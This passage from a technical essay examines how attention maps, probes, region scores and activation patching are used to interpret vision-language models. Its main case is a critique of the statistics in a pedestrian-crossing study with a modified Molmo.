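The researchers then fine-tuned the model on flood images and trained a linear probe on the hidden states at each cross-attention layer to predict depth. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. In the unmodified model, R² was negative at all eight layers. After fine-tuning, the probes could predict depth from layer 23 onward, with R² rising from −0.36 at layer 18 to 0.51 at layer 23 and between 0.55 and 0.56 at layers 28,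 33 and 38.

Selecting a layer by attention alone would have led to layer 13 instead, where fine-tuning reduced attention entropy most, from 7.31 to 7.01. But a linear probe could not recover depth from that layer (R² = −0.32).

Fuad and Qian also tried all 255 combinations of the eight layers and picked the best one for each of 383 conditions, such as a particular vehicle, prompt and depth. The best combinations used 3.1 layers on average and cut the mean error from 12.5 to 4.8 cm. However, choosing from so many combinations separately for each condition will pick up lucky results as well as useful layers. Layer 13 appeared in fewer than a quarter of the best combinations, which is more informative than the size of the gain.

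Selective fine-tuning is a better test. When the team trained only layers 8, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, the average error on 960 test images was 3.5 cm. When they trained only layers 3 and 13, which they had marked as unhelpful in their analysis, the error was 6.1 cm. The second version also had only a third as many trainable parameters, so the choice of layers may not account for the whole difference.

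### Whether good focus predicts a right answer

Xi and colleagues report figures that appear to support trusting an answer more when the heatmap highlights the relevant object. The relevant region's share of attention was 13.1% in 100 correctly answered questions, compared with 4.2% in 100 wrongly answered ones. The questions came from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is present in a picture.

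These percentages measure attention between image tokens, not from the question to the image. Xi and colleagues averaged attention across the heads in each layer and linked two image tokens whenever the attention weight from one to the other was at least 0.1. Each percentage is the share of links with at least one end on the object. In one of their examples, a question about a traffic light, only layers 23 and 24 had such links within the relevant region.

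In these models, the image comes before the question, so the causal mask makes these links the same for every question about a picture. The question only determines which object counts as relevant. The gap between 13.1% and 4.2% may mean that models answer better about objects that are prominent in their processing of the image. It can't be evidence that the question directed attention to the right place.

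Object size could produce the same gap, since a large object covers more tokens, takes part in more links and is easier to recognize. POPE also includes questions about absent objects, which have no region. If the sample included such questions, the share for those questions would be zero, and the comparison would be distorted if they were split unevenly between right and wrong answers.

Mann and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, finding almost no correlation between these attention measures and correctness. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on POPE, open-ended questions and custom tasks about counting and spatial relations. Across 3,090 pooled samples, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of separate clusters in the attention map. In one case, PaliGemma's attention was tightly concentrated on a single area of a picture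 of a dog on a surfboard, but the model answered that the dog was not wearing a collar, even though a red one was plainly visible.

Both measures depend on the shape of an attention map but not on where the attention falls. Heads A and B in the earlier table have equal entropy, although only A attends to the signal. A near-zero correlation therefore shows that sharp focus in general is a poor guide to correctness, but focus on the right object may still be a better one.

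Other results from Mann and colleagues suggest that the maps do contain some relevant information. They trained a neural network on LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers, and its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.725, compared with 0.504 for entropy alone. The network may have learned partly to recognize difficult pictures. Restricting the analysis to the most influential heads also changed the result for PaliGemma. The attention measures then explained up to 8% of the variation in its correctness, a correlation of about 0.28, but less than 1% for the other two models.

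Hiding the most-attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. This indicates that the models used information in those patches, but a comparison with randomly hidden patches is needed to tell how much of the loss comes from hiding the most-attended ones in particular.

When a model almost always attends to the right object, that attention can be essential to its answers and still barely correlate with whether they are correct. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and attends to the right object in 630 of the correct cases and 264 of the 300 wrong ones. Its answers are then right 70% of the time when it attends to the right object and 66% of the time when it doesn't, so attention is nearly useless for predicting errors. Hiding the object could still ruin most of the answers.

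Measurements by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. In later layers, marked evidence received more attention per token than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. They then darkened the areas that received little attention and asked the question again. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models, which suggests that the models had located useful evidence but did not fully use it.

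LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, 11.1 points, but because of memory problems the researchers used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5. The gains in those models therefore do not show that they had located the evidence themselves. The Qwen and Gemma models used their own maps and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. The second prompt also told the model to use words from the highlighted region, which may account for part of the improvement.

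Xi and colleagues add a reason to be careful about which heads go into an attention map. They replaced the attention scores of selected heads with random noise, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE rose slightly, from 86.5% to 87.5%. They conclude that much of the attention to images is redundant. The result depends heavily on which heads are selected, though. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, replacing the scores of a middle band of heads left average accuracy on a broad benchmark at 67.8%, while replacing those of every head in the chosen layers lowered it to 30.1%. A map that mixes a few essential heads with dispensable ones may correlate with nothing.

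How to read a map also depends on the question. For a question about a collar, a good map should be concentrated on the one small region that is relevant. Mann and colleagues found scattered attention in 22% of correct cases, often for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. "Is it safe to cross the street?" lies between these extremes. The signal may determine the answer, but so may a turning car or a cyclist at the edge of the frame. A map with three bright areas could therefore be better than a map with one. A head that attends only to the signal would get a perfect score for that region even when the danger comes from a car outside it.

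## The pedestrian-crossing study and its statistics

Abdulrahman and colleagues gave their modified Molmo three street scenes with the same question, "Is it safe to cross the street?", and looked for heads whose attention fell on a marked part of each scene. They found many and concluded that the question directs the model's attention to what matters for safety. Their scores show that some heads attend strongly to the marked areas, but the evidence that the question causes this is much weaker, and a search this large could produce the results in the team's tables by chance.

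### The scenes and the altered encoder

The team built its own collection of street images and video montages, some real and some AI-generated, but doesn't report how many it used. It chose clear, unobstructed views so that attention would be easy to locate. That is sensible for developing a tool, but it makes the test easier, because an uncluttered scene has little besides the pedestrians, crosswalk and signal to draw the model's attention. The first of the three scenes is a simple crossing with a "Don't Walk" hand. The second is a busier crossing with an approaching truck, and the third has broken crosswalk stripes and a bus on the left.

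The vision encoder in the modified model is an Analysis-by-Synthesis Vision Transformer, or AbSViT, a design that Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, based on an old idea about human vision. On this view, perception combines the incoming image with expectations about what produced it. In AbSViT, the question takes the place of the expectation, and the encoder processes each image in four steps:

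1. It runs once in the normal way and produces an output vector zᵢ for each patch.
2. It multiplies each zᵢ by α · sim(ξ, zᵢ). Here ξ is a vector that represents the question, sim is the cosine similarity with negative values set to 0, and α is a fixed scaling factor.
3. A separate linear transformation for each layer turns the reweighted vectors into a feedback signal F for that layer.
4. The encoder runs again on the same image, and each layer adds its feedback to the values of its attention heads.

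In the second run, a head therefore computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) (V + F)

As an example with invented two-dimensional vectors, let ξ = (1, 0) and α = 1. A patch on the signal has the output (4, 3), a patch on the road (3, 4) and a patch of sky (−3, 4). Their cosine similarities with ξ are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, so the encoder feeds back (3.2, 2.4) for the signal, (1.8, 2.4) for the road and nothing for the sky.

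The feedback enters only the values, so the first layer's queries and keys are the same in both runs. The patches in that layer attend to one another as before but pass on different content, which changes the hidden states and therefore the queries and keys of every later layer. When Shi and colleagues added the feedback directly to the queries and keys, a small model's accuracy on ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, was 73.3% instead of 74.1%.

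The benefit for answering questions is small. On VQA v2.0, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, Shi and colleagues report 68.72% accuracy with AbSViT and 67.89% with the same encoder without feedback. Feedback that ignored the question gave 67.99%, so most of the gain came from reweighting by the question. However, a CLIP encoder, which learns by matching pictures to captions, reached 69.69% without any feedback. Molmo's original encoder is also a CLIP model, according to Deitke and colleagues, so Molmo might not gain anything. The second run more than doubles the encoder's computation.

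Shi and colleagues describe limits of AbSViT that matter for a street scene. They first trained it on ImageNet, where most pictures show a single object, and found that it learned only weak question-directed attention. To compensate, they raised α from 1 to 10 for question answering, but the model still highlighted some dogs along with the person when asked "What is the person holding?"

The reweighting also uses a single vector for the whole question. Patches showing a street or crosswalk might well be similar to the vector for "Is it safe to cross the street?", but safety has no characteristic appearance, so the encoder could emphasize the objects the question names without distinguishing a "Don't Walk" hand from a "Walk" figure.

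The City College team trained the feedback path on VQA v2.0, which has over 1.1 million questions. The dataset pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model can't succeed by always answering "yes". This gave the feedback path practice at selecting visual details that change an answer. The training probably added little other knowledge, because Molmo's original training data already included part of VQA v2.0. Each pair changes the image and keeps the question fixed, whereas top-down attention involves different questions about the same image. VQA v2.0 has several questions for most images, so the model could learn this too, but the team doesn't test whether it did. The team also doesn't report the modified model's accuracy on any benchmark or its answers in the three scenes.

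### The region score

To score a head, the team's function region_attention_score starts with a mask around the area of interest. It computes the attention density s inside the mask, meaning the amount of attention per unit of area, and does the same for hundreds of randomly placed areas. If the random densities have mean m and standard deviation σ, the z-score is

z = (s − m)/σ

The percentile is the share of random areas with a lower density than the marked one. The empirical p-value estimates how often a random area would do at least as well. If b of w random areas do so, the usual formula is

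p = (b + 1)/(w + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which this formula is exact. The 1 in the numerator counts the marked area itself. Without it, p would be zero whenever no random area scored as high. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that a p-value of zero makes no sense, because a complete list of possible draws would include the observed one.

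Suppose s is 0.0018, m is 0.0010 and σ is 0.0004. Then z is 2. If none of 300 random areas reaches 0.0018, the percentile is 100 and p is 1/301, or 0.003. If six reach it, p is 7/301, or 0.023.

A low p-value means that few random places in the picture received as much attention as the masked region. Many of those places will be sky, asphalt or blank wall. A region containing people or a traffic signal may draw more attention simply because it has strong edges and recognizable objects, whatever the user asked. Comparing the signal with a shop sign or a parked car of similar size would be a harder test.

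The team doesn't say what the mask covers in each scene, or whether it was drawn before anyone looked at the heatmaps. The second omission is more serious, because a mask drawn around a bright spot will score higher than random areas regardless of what the spot contains.

### Three tables of heads

For each scene, the team lists eight pairs of a head and a text token under the title "Extreme Localization Heads", with thresholds of z above 1.5 and p below 0.01. The table below merges the three lists. The entry "safe" 11/16, for example, means the attention map for the word "safe" in layer 11, head 16. The answer label is a word that the prompt inserts before the model's answer.

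| "Don't Walk" scene | z | Truck scene | z | Bus scene | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "?" 19/26 | 2.37 | "street" 15/4 | 2.79 | ":" 4/23 | 3.60 |
| "safe" 11/16 | 1.96 | "street" 15/3 | 2.79 | "cross" 10/22 | 3.48 |
| "to" 26/23 | 1.96 | "street" 16/3 | 2.74 | "Is" 2/12 | 3.40 |
| "to" 21/25 | 1.95 | "street" 17/26 | 2.39 | "to" 10/22 | 3.37 |
| "safe" 17/2 | 1.86 | "cross" 14/5 | 2.20 | "it" 10/22 | 3.06 |
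| "it" 23/19 | 1.84 | "?" 13/13 | 1.97 | "street" 6/0 | 3.02 |
| "?" 19/21 | 1.81 | "?" 12/19 | 1.96 | "the" 10/21 | 2.95 |
| "street" 19/26 | 1.78 | ":" 13/13 | 1.87 | answer label 10/21 | 2.92 |

The team interprets these results as a division of labor. In the first scene, the map for "safe" in layer 11 highlights the pedestrian and the signal. In the bus scene, the map for "cross" from layer 10, head 22 covers the crosswalk stripes, the edges of the asphalt and the bus. The team calls this a "navigable terrain head". It also reports that the pedestrians' faces and bodies stay dark in the maps for action words, and infers that the model deliberately ignores them because they are irrelevant to whether it is safe to cross. It interprets "?", ":" and "to" as points where the model collects information from the whole scene before answering.

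All 24 rows have a percentile of 100.0 and a p-value of 0.003. Both mean that no random area scored as high as the marked one. The p-value is consistent with the smallest possible for 300 random areas, but the team says only that it used "hundreds", and any number from 285 to 399 would round to the same result. Because every p-value is at its minimum, the p-values can't be used to rank the heads. For example, the "street" map (z = 1.78) and the ":" map (z = 3.60) both have a p-value of 0.003.

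The lower z-scores are odd for areas that scored higher than every random one. If the random scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 300 would typically lie about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and a score of 1.78 would rank far from the top. The random scores must have had a short upper tail. This could happen if the random areas were large and often overlapped the marked one. For example, if about a fifth of them contained the same bright spot and the rest contained almost no attention, the areas with the spot would have z-scores near 2. The marked area could then rank first by a small margin over dozens of others. A histogram of the random scores would show whether this happened.

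### How many heads would pass by chance

The question has eight tokens, and the prompt adds a label before the question and another before the answer, each followed by a colon. That makes 12 text tokens. Molmo-7B-D has 784 heads, so there are 784 × 12 = 9,408 pairs of a head and a token.

With 300 random areas, p is below 0.01 if at most two of them match the marked area. If the marked area were no different from a random one, this would happen with probability 3/301, so on average about 94 of the 9,408 combinations per scene would pass. About 31 of them would reach the smallest possible p-value, nearly four times as many as the eight rows listed for each scene.

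These averages hold whether or not the heads are independent, but correlation between heads makes the count vary more from scene to scene. The correlation is likely to be strong here because every combination in a scene uses the same mask. Hundreds of combinations may pass at once if the mask contains a patch that many heads attend strongly to, and perhaps none will if it doesn't.

The team states that "hundreds of heads" are statistically significant, but whether that is more than chance would produce depends on the threshold. It gives neither the threshold nor the exact count. If a head counts as significant when at least one of its 12 maps has p below 0.01, about 89 of the 784 heads would qualify by chance, assuming the maps are independent. With the common threshold of 0.05, about 360 would. A count well above chance would be evidence that the marked areas are special, though the reason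 could still be their edges and objects rather than the question.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that uncorrected searches of this kind can produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, a language model, using random weights so that the network has learned nothing. Some components of the hidden states across its layers still correlated significantly with whether film-review sentences were positive or negative.

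The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 9,408 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, a p-value would have to be about 0.000005 or lower to pass. That would take at least 188,159 random areas, and a large photograph has only roughly 1,000 high-resolution tokens, too few to meaningfully distinguish that many areas. The milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. With 300 random areas and a limit of 5%, results at p = 0.003 would pass only if at least 626 combinations reached that value.

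Another solution needs less computation and uses the existing 300 random areas. The researcher treats each random area as if it were the marked one, computes its z-score for all 9,408 combinations and keeps the highest. If the marked area's highest z-score exceeds all 300 of these maxima, p is 1/301 for the entire search. The comparison is fair because every area's maximum comes from the same number of combinations, and any correlation between heads affects the marked and random areas equally.

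### No head recurs across the scenes

A head specialized in crossings should turn up in more than one crossing scene. The rows for the "Don't Walk" scene include seven different heads in layers 11 to 26, those for the truck scene seven in layers 12 to 17, and those for the bus scene five in layers 2 to 10. No head appears in two scenes, but three random selections of these sizes from 784 heads would also have no overlap about 86% of the time.

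This doesn't rule out a common head. Each list has only eight rows, so a head could score well in every scene and still miss the list in two of them. The scenes might also require different information, with the signal decisive in one and the bus in another. The team could easily check for a common head by looking up the scores of layer 10, head 22 in the other two scenes.

Some heads in vision-language models do recur reliably. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for them with 1,000 pictures, each paired with a phrase describing one object. They discarded heads that gave the image little attention, then noted the ten remaining heads with the most compact attention maps for each picture. To measure compactness, they marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped neighboring marked patches into clusters and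 computed the entropy of the cluster sizes. The entropy is 0 for a map with one cluster and high for a map with many scattered clusters.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 made the top ten most often, followed by head 13 of the same layer. Although Kang and colleagues selected heads without using the object's location, the attention maps of the heads they selected more often also overlapped better with the described object, with rank correlations above 0.7 in every model. By combining the maps of three heads, they located objects almost as well as some models fine-tuned for the task. On the validation set of the RefCOCO benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5 with this method, compared with 87.0 for the fine-tuned Shikra-7B.

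Unlike the phrases in that study, "Is it safe to cross the street?" doesn't name what to find, so heads for crossing safety may be less consistent or may not exist. Testing for them wouldn't require 1,000 scenes. Suppose the team read a single text token, which leaves 784 heads to test, and scored them on 20 independent scenes. A head would beat 300 random areas by chance in one scene out of 301. The probability of doing so in three or more scenes is about 1 in 25,000, so about 0.03 of the 784 heads would be expected to do so by chance. A head that beat all 300 random areas in three of the 20 scenes would therefore be worth investigating.

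A head that recurs across scenes might still have nothing to do with crossings. Photographers tend to put pedestrians near the middle of the frame, so a head that always attends to the middle would also recur. A researcher can check for this by scoring each attention map again with the mask from a different scene. A head that scores equally well with the wrong mask attends to a part of the frame regardless of what is in it.

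### Words that come before "cross"

The causal mask creates another problem for the team's interpretation. In the ordinary Molmo, the position of "Is" has access to the image, the label before the question and "Is" itself, but not to "safe", "cross" or "street". Its map would be the same for "Is it raining?". Yet "Is" has a z-score of 3.40 in the bus scene, the third highest of all 24 rows. The word "it", which also comes before "safe", appears in two rows. A colon has the highest score, but the team doesn't specify whether this is the one before the question or the one before the answer.

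The "navigable terrain head" is the clearest example. Its z-score is 3.48 for "cross", which the team attributes to the model treating "cross" as a verb of navigation. But the same head scores 3.37 for "to" and 3.06 for "it", which the model processes before "cross", so the head evidently attends to this area with or without the verb.

The team also interprets the attention at "to" as representing the path of someone crossing. At that position, the ordinary model has processed only "Is it safe to" of the question, which could continue with "park here". The model could attend to the crosswalk because language models learn to predict the next word, and a picture of a crosswalk makes "cross" a likely next word. In that case, the attention would help the model predict the rest of the question and might contribute nothing to judging safety.

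The altered encoder can get around the mask because its image tokens can already contain information about crossing. A head that reads them at "Is" could then respond to the meaning of the whole question. The feedback is meant to work this way, but this would undermine the claim that individual words trigger particular heads, because every position would read image tokens that the question had already changed.

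Attention at "Is" could isolate the effect of the feedback. The researcher runs the same scene with "Is it safe to cross the street?" and then with "Is it sunny in this picture?". In the ordinary Molmo, all 784 maps for "Is" must be the same for both questions, apart from rounding, so any larger difference in the modified version must come from the feedback. The region score would then show whether the safety question moves attention toward the signal or changes the map in some other way.

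The interpretation of punctuation fits the causal mask better. The question mark is the first position where the ordinary model has read the entire question, so it is a natural place to combine the question with the image. Kang and colleagues read attention from the last text token for the same reason, and in one of their examples that token is a period. The City College team calls such tokens information "sinks", meaning that they gather information, unlike attention sinks, which draw weight without contributing content. The team also claims that these heads calculate "hazard potential" from the movement of people and vehicles, but the maps don't support this because they show only where a head attends.

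The claim about faces has a similar weakness. The team describes the dark areas over the pedestrians as "active suppression" and "negative masks". But attention weights are never negative, and blue on the heatmap means only that an area received much less weight than the brightest one, as most areas do on a typical map. To show that the model suppresses attention to faces, the team would need to find that faces receive less attention than other areas of the same size, and that this changes when the question is about a face.

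### Comparing questions and encoders

The region score compares areas of the image under a single question, so it can't "definitively prove" a strong correlation between attention and the question, although Abdulrahman and colleagues write that it can. Measuring the effect of the question requires changing the question and keeping the image the same.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, combined both comparisons. They used 4,370 questions about text in photographs and marked the box containing each answer. They recorded attention to the image when the model started its answer, averaged it over the heads of each layer and divided it by the attention under a neutral prompt. They then divided the total inside the marked box by the average total for all boxes of the same size. In four models, this ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers, with 95% confidence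 intervals computed over the whole dataset. It was about equally high for right and wrong answers, so even a well-controlled region score would not show that a model's judgment of a crossing is correct.

For street scenes, questions about other objects would be more informative than a neutral prompt. "Is the bus full?" should draw attention to the bus, and "Is the man smiling?" to a face that the model supposedly ignores. If the face gets little attention even when the question is about the man's smile, then its low attention under the safety question is not evidence that the model deliberately ignores it.

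The comparison between encoders needs the same treatment. The team credits the feedback path with focusing attention on safety-critical features, but its only direct evidence is one pair of heatmaps, with feedback on the left and the baseline encoder on the right. It reports no region scores for the baseline, and it describes the improvement in the model's written output as "minor". Scores for both encoders would still be hard to interpret with only one question. Here are invented average z-scores for a pedestrian signal:

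| | "Is it safe to cross the street?" | "Is the man smiling?" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Encoder with feedback | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The feedback raises the score in the first column from 1.5 to 2.4, but the other columns show that the modified encoder makes the signal prominent under both questions and depends less on the question than the ordinary encoder does. Top-down attention would require a larger difference in the second row than in the first.

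A last control checks the scoring method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with randomized weights, because some false findings survive a correction for multiple tests. For Molmo, a researcher could keep the trained encoder and randomize the language model. If the marked areas still score higher than the random ones, the score reflects properties of the image tokens unrelated to understanding the question, such as unusually large vectors at high-contrast edges.

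The City College team has made these checks fairly easy. It names the function for each step and a GitHub repository for the code, and it lists its results by layer, head and word, so another group can look for the same heads. Testing heads against random areas is also more rigorous than presenting a few striking heatmaps, as many studies do. Most of the missing controls only require running the existing functions with more scenes, other questions and the original encoder. These controls would show what directs the model's attention, but not whether its answer depends on that attention, which the team investigated separately with activation patching.

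## Swapping activations between two questions

Activation patching tests whether an answer depends on a layer. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copies hidden states from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied states contained information that the later layers use. The City College team used the method with pairs of contrasting questions. The interpretation of a swap depends on which tokens the researcher copies and whether the two runs differ in the question or the picture.

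### One photograph, two questions

Pointing questions suit this method because Molmo answers them with coordinates, written as text on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, a photograph might show a traffic light at x = 31 and a pedestrian at x = 62. The source run, which supplies the hidden states, uses the question "Point to the pedestrian". The target run, which receives them, uses "Point to the traffic light". In both runs, the researcher supplies the fixed opening of the answer, so the next token is the first digit of x.

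1. Run the source question and store the hidden state of every token after every layer.
2. Run the target question and record the model's scores for the next token.
3. Run the target question again. After layer ℓ, replace the hidden state of a chosen token with the stored state from the source run, and let the remaining layers continue normally.
4. Record the new scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer.

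Let M be the model's score for the digit "6" minus its score for "3". M is positive when the model favors the pedestrian and negative when it favors the traffic light. The effect of patching layer ℓ is

E(ℓ) = M(patched at ℓ) − M(unpatched)

To compare examples, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) normalizes such effects by the difference in score between the two unpatched runs. A normalized effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and 1 means that it moved the score to that of the source run.

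In the invented sweep below, M is −6.0 in the target run and 5.0 in the source run, a difference of 11.0. The researcher copies activations only at the last token before the answer. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

| Layer | Patched M | Effect | Normalized effect | First digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 3 |
| 12 | −5.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 16 | −3.4 | 2.6 | 0.24 | 3 |
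| 18 | −0.6 | 5.4 | 0.49 | 3 |
| 19 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 0.69 | 6 |
| 22 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 0.95 | 6 |
| 27 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 1.00 | 6 |

The answer flips from the traffic light to the pedestrian at layer 19, but the effect rises gradually from layer 12 onward. A researcher who records only the flip misses this rise.

### The City College version

Abdulrahman and colleagues describe almost the same procedure. They pair a "positive" prompt about one action or object with a "negative" prompt about another. While the model processes the negative prompt, their function patch_and_run inserts the stored hidden states from the positive prompt, one layer at a time. They look for the layer at which the output coordinates flip, and claim that this identifies the depth at which the model makes high-level decisions and locates objects.

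The team publishes no flip layer or other patching result in its report. The results section has only heatmaps, pictures of the token grid and tables of region scores. The team also doesn't name the prompts or specify which token positions the function copies. It proposes comparing flip layers between the ordinary encoder and the one with feedback, but gives no numbers for this comparison. It therefore publishes no evidence for its claim that patching "successfully elucidates the 'black box'".

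### Why a flip layer is not where the decision is made

A sweep over the last token always produces a flip if the two runs give different answers. The next token depends only on the last position's final hidden state, so copying that state gives the source answer. In the first layers, the last token's hidden state usually contains little information about the question, so copying it changes almost nothing. The answer has to flip somewhere in between, so finding a flip layer is not in itself a discovery about the model.

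The location of the flip depends on which token the researcher copies. The next table, also invented, adds a sweep that copies the noun instead. ("Traffic light" may be two tokens and "pedestrian" one. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) handles such cases by using a word's last token, which here would be "light".)

| Layer | Normalized effect, noun | Normalized effect, last token |
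|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 19 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 22 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

At layer 4, replacing the noun's hidden state is nearly the same as changing the question. By layer 19, attention has copied information from "light" to later tokens, so replacing the noun's state has little effect. The answer flips when the normalized effect exceeds 0.55 (6/11). Patching the noun no longer flips it by layer 16, and patching the last token starts to flip it at layer 19. Together, the two sweeps show roughly when information about the request moves from the noun to the end of the prompt, but they don't identify a layer that determines where the model points.

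Copying the activations at every position removes the threshold. The two questions must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Whichever layer the researcher patches, all later layers then receive exactly what they received in the source run, so the next token must be the same as in that run. Patching an early layer is equivalent to asking the other question, while patching a late layer copies over the finished answer.

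Coordinates are harder to score because the model writes them one digit at a time. When it writes the second digit, the layers before the patch can still read the target question. If the pedestrian is at 62.4 and the traffic light at 31.8, a patch could produce 61.8, which looks like a successful flip even though only the first digit came from the source run. Scoring each digit separately would reveal this.

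A hidden state also accumulates the output of earlier layers. Copying it after layer 19 copies everything that layers 0 to 19 added, so if the answer flips, that doesn't mean layer 19 caused the flip. To find out what one layer contributes, a researcher can copy only the output of one of its attention heads or of its feed-forward block. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patches Qwen3-VL-8B at all of these levels, one token and one layer at a time.

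### Separating the request from the answer

Even with a single token, the copied information can change from layer to layer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, using pictures of three colored squares and questions about the color of the square on one side of another. The source and target runs differed in both the colors and the direction asked about. In their example, the correct square is the leftmost one in the target picture, which is red, and the third one in the source picture, which is black. The third square in the target picture is blue. After a patch at the last token, the answer "red" would mean that the patch had no effect, "blue" that it transferred the position of the correct square, and "black" that it transferred the finished answer.

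In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, patching had no effect through layer 19. At layers 20 to 22 the model answered "blue", and from layer 23 onward it answered "black". The layer a researcher would name therefore depends on whether they are looking for any change in the answer (layer 20) or for the source answer (layer 23). Cui and colleagues averaged the results over 100 pairs of runs and found the same order in the other four models they tested.

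A sweep with a single photograph can't make this distinction. If the patched model points to the pedestrian at x = 62, it may have received the request to look for a pedestrian or the finished coordinate 62. A second photograph separates the two. Suppose the source run uses a photograph in which the pedestrian is at x = 18, and the target run keeps the original photograph:

- An output of 31 means that the patch had no effect.
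- An output of 62 means that it transferred the request, because the model now points to the pedestrian in its own photograph.
- An output of 18 means that it transferred the finished answer.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses the same principle and builds each pair so that each kind of information a patch could carry leads to a different answer.

Yes/no questions are much less informative. If the model answers "No" to "Is it safe to cross the street?" and "Yes" to "Is there a crosswalk?", patching a late layer can change the second answer to "No" without transferring anything about safety. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, patched LLaVA-1.5 between two false statements about the same picture, one the model had correctly rejected and one it had wrongly accepted. This corrected about 23% of the wrong answers. The copied states could have contained a reason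 to reject the statement or just the answer "FALSE".

Thube also attributes the strongest effects to cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have, so the findings about layers are hard to interpret. The controls are more useful. Copying a run's states back into the same run should change nothing, and any change points to a programming error. Copying states from an unrelated run tests whether any disturbance would flip the answer. In the street example, states from "Point to the bicycle" should move the output to the bicycle. If they move it to the pedestrian, the original flip had little to do with the word "pedestrian".

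### Swapping the picture instead

In the ordinary Molmo, the causal mask keeps the activations of the image tokens and the shared words "Point to the" identical in both runs, so copying them changes nothing at any layer. A question swap can therefore show how the request moves through the text tokens, but not which part of the picture the answer depends on.

In the modified City College model, copying only the image tokens in the same way, from the pedestrian run into the traffic-light run, directly tests the feedback path. Any effect larger than rounding error must come from the feedback. If the model then pointed to the pedestrian, the feedback would have changed the image tokens enough to override the words of the question.

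To trace the visual evidence, the researcher keeps the question and changes the picture. For the crosswalk, the pair could be two versions of one photograph, one with a raised hand on the signal and one with a walking figure. If copying the image tokens' activations at a given layer from the walking-figure run into the raised-hand run changes "No" to "Yes", the later layers still use information about the signal from those tokens.

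Earlier work with vision-language models often created the second run by adding random noise to the image vectors, so that the model could no longer answer. The researcher then restored one component at a time to see which brought back the answer. But noise produces vectors unlike any the model has learned to handle, so a component may appear important only because restoring it repairs the damage. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced the noise with pairs of meaningful images that differ in one property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. For text, they swapped words for others with the same number of tokens. They measured how much a patch raised the probability of the correct answer and changed the score difference between the correct and wrong answers.

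The choice of corruption changed which layers looked important. In BLIP, an older vision-language model, patching feed-forward blocks highlighted only the last layers when the corruption was noise, but highlighted the middle layers with the meaningful pairs. Altered pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion gave results similar to the pairs. Such pictures are useful for street scenes because photographs that differ only in the signal are hard to find.

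Most of the original pairs were different photographs, so their backgrounds could vary. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that the encoders are robust to such variation. That is plausible for a puppy that fills much of the frame, but less so for a pedestrian signal that covers one or two tokens. The rest of the street could easily matter more than the signal, so it is safer to create each pair by editing a single photograph.

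*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* still uses noise, adding enough to all visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. This may be adequate for finding where visual information of any kind enters the answer, but it removes the rest of the street scene along with the detail the question is about. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* instead patches activations between an original picture and a mirror-swapped one, using questions such as whether a thermometer is to the left or right of a desktop.

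### The blue banana and the last token

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) swapped pictures to study why models sometimes call a blue banana yellow. They found that the visible color was about equally clear in the hidden states whether the model reported that color or the usual one. They therefore attribute the errors to arbitration, their term for how the model resolves a conflict between the picture and its prior knowledge.

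To test which tokens matter, the researchers ran nine models on 100 altered pictures each. At one layer per model, they copied hidden states from a run with the normal picture, such as a yellow banana, into the run with the altered one. They chose that layer based on where the visible color overtakes the usual color in a readout from the last token. The table gives the range across models.

| Tokens copied | Answers that flipped from the visible color to the usual one |
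|---|---|
| Last token | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| Every token | 60–84% |

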